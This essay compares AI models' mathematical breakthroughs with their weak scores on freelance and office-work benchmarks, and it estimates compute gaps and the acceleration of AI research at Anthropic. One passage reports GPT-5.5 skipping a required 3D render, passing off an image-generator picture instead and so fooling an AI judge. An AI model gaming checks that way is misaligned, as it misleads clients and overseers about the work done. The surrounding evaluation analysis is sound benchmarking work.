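The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI's work counts only if they vote that a reasonable client would find it at least as acceptable.

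When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of its freelance projects. The most common problem was amateurish quality, which affected 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too early. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had just overturned an 87-year-old conjecture but still succeeded on only 15.8% of the projects, about twice the rate of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

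The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test that gave each model generous resources: a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it had always spent that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The actual cost was lower because many projects didn't use the whole budget.

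The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it from a 3D model. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using that kind of software. Lean checks proofs far more reliably than the AI judge evaluated these projects, so OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on it when their models wrote hundreds of thousands of lines.

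### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the result.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long, and most employers would want a success rate above 80%.

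By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide range to a shortage of very long tasks. METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new measurements, GPT-6 Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

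A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

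Outside software, how long a project takes a person may have no effect on whether a model can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, models are no less likely to succeed on projects that took freelancers longer. In minutes, they can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This is another reason to doubt that the horizon-length argument explains difficulty in general.

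METR's update also included open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is a small piece of research whose hard part is deciding what to ask, so the failure to design useful tests is as much a weakness in theory building as in office work.

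Another recent test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour working days in which an agent's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days successfully, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

### Reliability on repeated tries

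Models also make mistakes on tasks that almost anyone can do. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* describes a question that, in August 2026, Claude Fable got wrong and Google's Gemini got right. GPT-5.6 Sol answered it correctly on only some tries. The writer, who had praised Fable a few weeks earlier for resolving the Jacobian conjecture, admitted overlooking how unreliable it was.

The results for coding are quite different. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested each model three times on 21 programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. These totals imply that it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, so requiring success in all three runs instead of just one lowers its score by only one or two tasks.

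### Discoveries and routine scores from the same months

The table compares the main discoveries with the routine-work results closest to them in date. If no one has tested the model that made a discovery on routine work, the table gives results for the closest released model, or for a leading rival if there is nothing closer.

| Date | Mathematics | Routine work at about the same time | Match between models |
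|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | GPT-5 finds published answers to ten Erdős problems, but discovers none | GPT-5 does half of software tasks lasting 2 hours 17 minutes, and 1.7% of freelance projects | Same model |
| February to March 2026 | An OpenAI model proves about five of ten unpublished lemmas | Claude Opus 4.6 does half of software tasks lasting about 12 hours | Different companies |
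| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | GPT-5.5 does 6.3% of freelance projects | Nearest released model |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 disproves the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 does 15.8% of freelance projects | Same model |
| August to September 2026 | An internal version of Astra solves ten open problems | GPT-6 Astra meets every requirement in 31% of attempts at document tasks | Later version |
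| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 372 groups of results | GPT-6 Astra meets 65% of Epoch's requirements, but every task needs revision | Nearest released model |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of Epoch's standard for employees | Nearest released model |
| December 2026 | An OpenAI model constructs exotic four-dimensional spheres | GPT-6.2 Astra had fallen short of the same standard in November | Nearest released model |

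The routine-work column mixes several tests, so its numbers don't form a single trend. The index of freelance projects is the most useful for tracking progress because its projects and acceptance standard have stayed the same, though the Center gave later models better tools and bigger budgets.

### What a success rate of 9% is worth

The two columns also differ in how reliable the work must be, because one success in many tries is enough for a discovery, while someone doing routine work has to succeed nearly every time.

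Suppose a model succeeds on 9% of its attempts, about the rate OpenAI reported for its 4,000 open problems. If it attempts each of 4,000 open problems once, it makes 360 discoveries, and the other 3,640 problems remain unsolved, as they were before. If an accountant used the model for 4,000 tax returns and it succeeded at the same rate, 3,640 of the returns would be wrong.

Repeated attempts help a mathematician much more than an accountant, because Lean can identify a correct proof with almost no human effort, while a person has to check each tax return. If every attempt at a problem has an independent 9% chance of success, ten attempts give a 61% chance of at least one correct proof, and 32 give a 95% chance. At the same success rate, a model needs about 11 attempts on average to produce a correct tax return. If an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a return and one hour to check one,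 checking those attempts takes about 11 hours and saves no time. At a 9% success rate, AI saves labour only if checking an attempt takes less than 9% as long as doing the job.

Attempts at the same problem aren't really independent, as GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on most of Bloom's conjectures showed. If a model always solves the same 9% of problems and never solves the rest, retrying the failures doesn't help. A researcher can move on to a different problem, but an employee can't swap a client's project for an easier one.

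This advantage extends beyond mathematics. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets, a success rate of 11%. A biologist can measure which proteins attached and discard the rest, so a failure rate of nearly 90% is acceptable.

The human baselines in the two columns also differ. Hardly any mathematician could settle 9% of a long list of open problems in a few hours each, so the model's result there is superhuman. Freelancers had completed every project on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, so a score of 15.8% is far below human performance.

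The contrast is less strange when both kinds of work are judged by single attempts. Claude Fable 5 settled none of Bloom's 68 conjectures when it had one attempt at each, and it completed 15.8% of the freelance projects. By this measure, the hardest mathematical problems are harder for AI than freelance work, just as they are for people. But more ordinary research is easier for AI by this measure than ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra got seven of First Proof's ten October questions right from a single prompt, while all its work for Epoch needed revision. Stricter grading of the Epoch work might account for some of that difference, since First Proof's rules in June let a proof pass with minor revisions.

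### How the three readings fare

If discovery were much harder than routine expert work, models should have become reliable at office work before they settled any important conjecture. GDPval is the best evidence that they did. But on every test in which someone had to accept the finished work, models were still failing often when they made famous discoveries, and on the Remote Labor Index they failed most of the time. Inventing theories and choosing questions could still be much harder than routine work. Models have done little of either, but they also do badly at the judgement that ordinary jobs require, so their failures don't show that these parts of research are uniquely hard.

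The idea that AI becomes capable of discovery and routine work at the same time is better supported. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, while models went from finding other people's solutions to overturning well-known conjectures. This is only weak support, because almost everything AI can do improved over those months. Comparing successive models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in mathematics and moderately better on some office tasks, but it scored slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, likewise thought that Claude Fable 5.2, which had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, was not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

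Ease of checking explains the pattern best. Epoch and METR both found models strongest on tasks with clear, testable results and weakest on tasks that needed judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematical problems with definite answers. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games. Six months earlier, Chollet had described models as lost in these games. A computer can score both tests automatically. The same model scored 72.6% on a test of how well it uses ordinary computer programs.

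However, models are not always strong at tasks that are easy to check, because easy checking makes training possible but developers still have to do the training. Software is easier to check than most office work. Yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although it set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6 Astra's successor came first overall on 206 expert tasks but was bad at software engineering. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, where the result of every run is obvious, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

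## What the cases imply for the compute gap

The dates of the mathematical results give a rough estimate of how much effective compute separates contest problems from famous open ones. General-purpose models reached olympiad gold in July 2025. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months later, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months after gold. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) uses the same start and end points to illustrate how quickly AI became superhuman at solving open problems. Multiplying each lag by the growth rate of effective compute gives the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

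### From months to orders of magnitude

According to Epoch AI's trend figures, which predate 2026, physical training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. If physical compute grows at the middle of that range, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year, or about 1.13 OOMs. At that rate, effective compute grew by 0.9 OOMs in the ten months before the unit distance result and by 1.5 OOMs in the sixteen months before the Riemann proof.

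A low case can use Davidson's 2023 forecast that human investment alone would raise effective compute by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later, averaging about 0.5. Growth up to 2025 was more than twice as fast as that, but it may have slowed since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute to grow more slowly.

The high case comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If effective compute also grew twice as fast, it grew by 1.13 OOMs a year for the first three months after gold and 2.26 OOMs a year from then on.

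| Case | OOMs a year | Gold to unit distance, 10 months | Gold to Riemann, 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| Central | 1.13 | 0.9 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| High | 1.13, then 2.26 | 1.6 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |

The high case probably overstates the first lag, because an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture and METR studied only Anthropic.

All six figures are below Davidson's best guess of four OOMs, but they don't measure the same distance, because nothing ties olympiad gold to the 20% mark where his gap begins. A second calculation shows roughly where the Riemann proof falls on his scale:

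1. The largest training run of mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP. Two years of algorithmic progress since 2020, at three times a year, make that about 2.7e25 effective FLOP.
2. Another 4.4 years at 1.13 OOMs a year bring the total to about 2.5e30 by November 2026.
3. Doubling the growth rate from October 2025 would raise it to about 4e31.

Davidson's best-guess scenario puts the 20% mark at 1e32, which is above even the higher figure. Either AI began settling famous conjectures before it could do a fifth of the world's mental work, or the 20% mark is lower than he thought. The models' poor results on freelance projects support the first explanation. If it is right, proving theorems doesn't make the gap any wider, because AI learned to do it before reaching the 20% mark, where the gap begins.

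### Corrections to the estimate

Models may have been good enough to win gold some months before the July 2025 contest. An extra six months would add nearly 0.6 OOMs to each lag in the central case. But a model may also have been able to settle a conjecture before anyone asked it to, which would shorten the lags. Nobody has reported how earlier models would have done on the unit distance problem with the same effort.

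Accounting for the selection of famous successes raises the estimate more. The gold-level models solved five of six problems, whereas OpenAI's model got results on 9% of 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those results, so outsiders can't easily tell how typical the successes were. A fairer end point would be the date when a model can solve five of six important problems that specialists have failed to solve. Bloom's list suggests this is still some way off. If it happened in December 2027, the lag after gold would be 29 months, or 2.7 OOMs at the central rate.

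Reinforcement learning also raises the figure. Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress comes mostly from how efficiently models learn to predict text, so it may miss much of what developers gained by training models on scored attempts. Mathematics probably received an unusually large share of that training, because computers can score the attempts. If the effective compute devoted to mathematics grew ten times more than the total did, the lags would be one OOM longer than in the table.

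Spending on inference matters a great deal for some results and hardly at all for others. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, at least 6,500 times fewer. A single agent would presumably need much more training to solve Navier–Stokes. Including that problem among the end points therefore makes discovery seem to need less training than it does, but the October results need only a small correction. Because Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks, the Riemann lag is also too short as a measure of what Claude could do unaided.

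With these corrections, the compute gap between winning olympiad gold and reliably solving important mathematical problems is more likely to be two or three orders of magnitude than one. This is still a guess, because no company has published the training compute of the models involved.

The largest correction to the estimated compute gap is for work outside mathematics. As Davidson's reviewer argued, evidence from one kind of work gives only a lower limit for the whole gap. According to Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, such as choosing a new research direction.

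There may also be no single scale of difficulty. Fithian found that even within software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Forecasters who rely on effective compute also disagree about how quickly time horizons lengthen with it, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions. Without a single scale, the mathematical lag would be a poor guide to other fields, though its length would not change. A wide gap would also be more likely, because tasks that don't share a scale are unlikely to become automatable together.

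### Three shapes for the difficulty distribution

The same gap can mean very different things depending on which tasks are in it. The numbers below, invented to show the difference, are the effective compute needed beyond the 20% mark, in OOMs.

| Shape | Half of tasks | 90% of tasks | All tasks | What comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No particular kind of work |
| Research tail | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Original research |
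| Hard-to-check tail | 1 | 3 | 4 | Judgement, and work that depends on slow experiments |

The second and third shapes have equally wide gaps. With a research tail, AI would soon do nearly all paid mental work, then take almost three years, at the central growth rate, to learn the small remainder. With a hard-to-check tail, AI could be proving theorems while people still did much of the ordinary office work, because far more people are paid to exercise judgement than to do research.

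The best evidence for a narrow distribution is how fast AI has improved at freelance projects. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The odds of success therefore rose about sevenfold, from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 5.3. Effective compute grew by about 0.85 OOMs over those nine months at the central rate. To reach 90%, or nine successes for every failure, the odds would have to rise about another 48-fold, which would take about 1.7 more OOMs if they keep rising at the same rate per OOM.

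That figure is probably too low. Better tools and bigger budgets for later models account for some of the rise, and a freelance project has a clear brief that many jobs lack. Still, the rise suggests that not all office work requires several orders of magnitude more compute.

The mathematics results are strong evidence against a research tail, at least if research includes proving important theorems. A narrower version, in which only building theories and choosing questions come last, is still defensible, but there is no evidence that producing a good definition takes more effective compute than making a good business decision.

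The record best fits a tail of tasks whose results are hard to check. Such a tail is consistent with models settling a conjecture but misreading a failed experiment, and with hypotheses that appear within hours but wait months to be tested. A shortage of capable robots would delay the automation of purely physical work, but it would not add to a gap in cognitive tasks.

A tail of this kind is also the hardest to measure in FLOP. If models lack judgement mainly because developers have no good way to score it, adding compute might help very little. A better scoring method might then close most of the gap at once, much as Lean's checks allowed AlphaProof to learn from its own proofs. The discoveries so far therefore set no upper limit on the gap. They give good reason to stop placing theorem proving at its far end, but little reason to lower Davidson's estimate of four OOMs.

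### AI research at Anthropic

AI research combines both kinds of work. A computer can test whether a change to a training program improves a benchmark score, but somebody has to decide which changes are worth testing. Davidson assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work, and METR's assessment is the most direct evidence so far on whether it is.

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen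 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

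METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

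Doubling the growth rate of effective compute takes much more than doubling the pace of research. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and only algorithmic efficiency grows faster when AI helps researchers. At Epoch's rates, training compute contributes 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms contribute 0.48. To raise the total from 1.13 to 2.26 with training compute's contribution unchanged, algorithms would have to contribute 1.61, which is 3.4 times their former rate.

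Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and uses a slightly lower range of two to three times. She then assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of progress requires nine times as much labour. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Both estimates are very uncertain, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them, but the two estimates roughly agree, which makes a large effect more believable.

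AI research therefore seems to be among the kinds of work that AI is automating early. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. But the finding is about progress on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how far it applies to more complicated work. Since models still can't design useful tests of AI, AI has most likely automated much of the building and testing while people still make many of the choices about what to build.

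Faster research reduces the time needed to cross the compute gap but doesn't make the gap smaller. Four OOMs take about three and a half years at 1.13 OOMs a year, and less than two years at twice that rate. The time would fall further if AI's contribution kept growing.

### How forecasters have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%.

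The group's forecasts changed in the same direction. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier.

They moved much further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

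Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was METR's report. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of their model, from less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

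Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected much less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. None of these people gave a mathematical proof as their main reason for changing a forecast, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled only after they had written. Their updates are also much weaker evidence than several independent updates would be, because they all responded to the same partly redacted report.

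In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that others had combined. He wrote that he now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, because it is better at the work and improving faster than he had realised. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Without more computing, continued acceleration would require better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research despite limited computing for experiments, and that research to produce better AI.

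Davidson thought the report showed the first of these links to be much stronger than he had believed. Progress had roughly doubled without a matching increase in computing, which rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. It doesn't rule out a shortage later. Some of the speed-up also came from reinforcement learning, which had let the same effort improve AI more. He described himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project, but still expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerated beyond that.

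Others had little reason to change their views. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected something similar, based on the companies' statements and public results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. His reaction is compatible with the shorter forecasts, because METR's estimate of faster progress comes from well-specified tasks and Kapoor was talking about open-ended ones.
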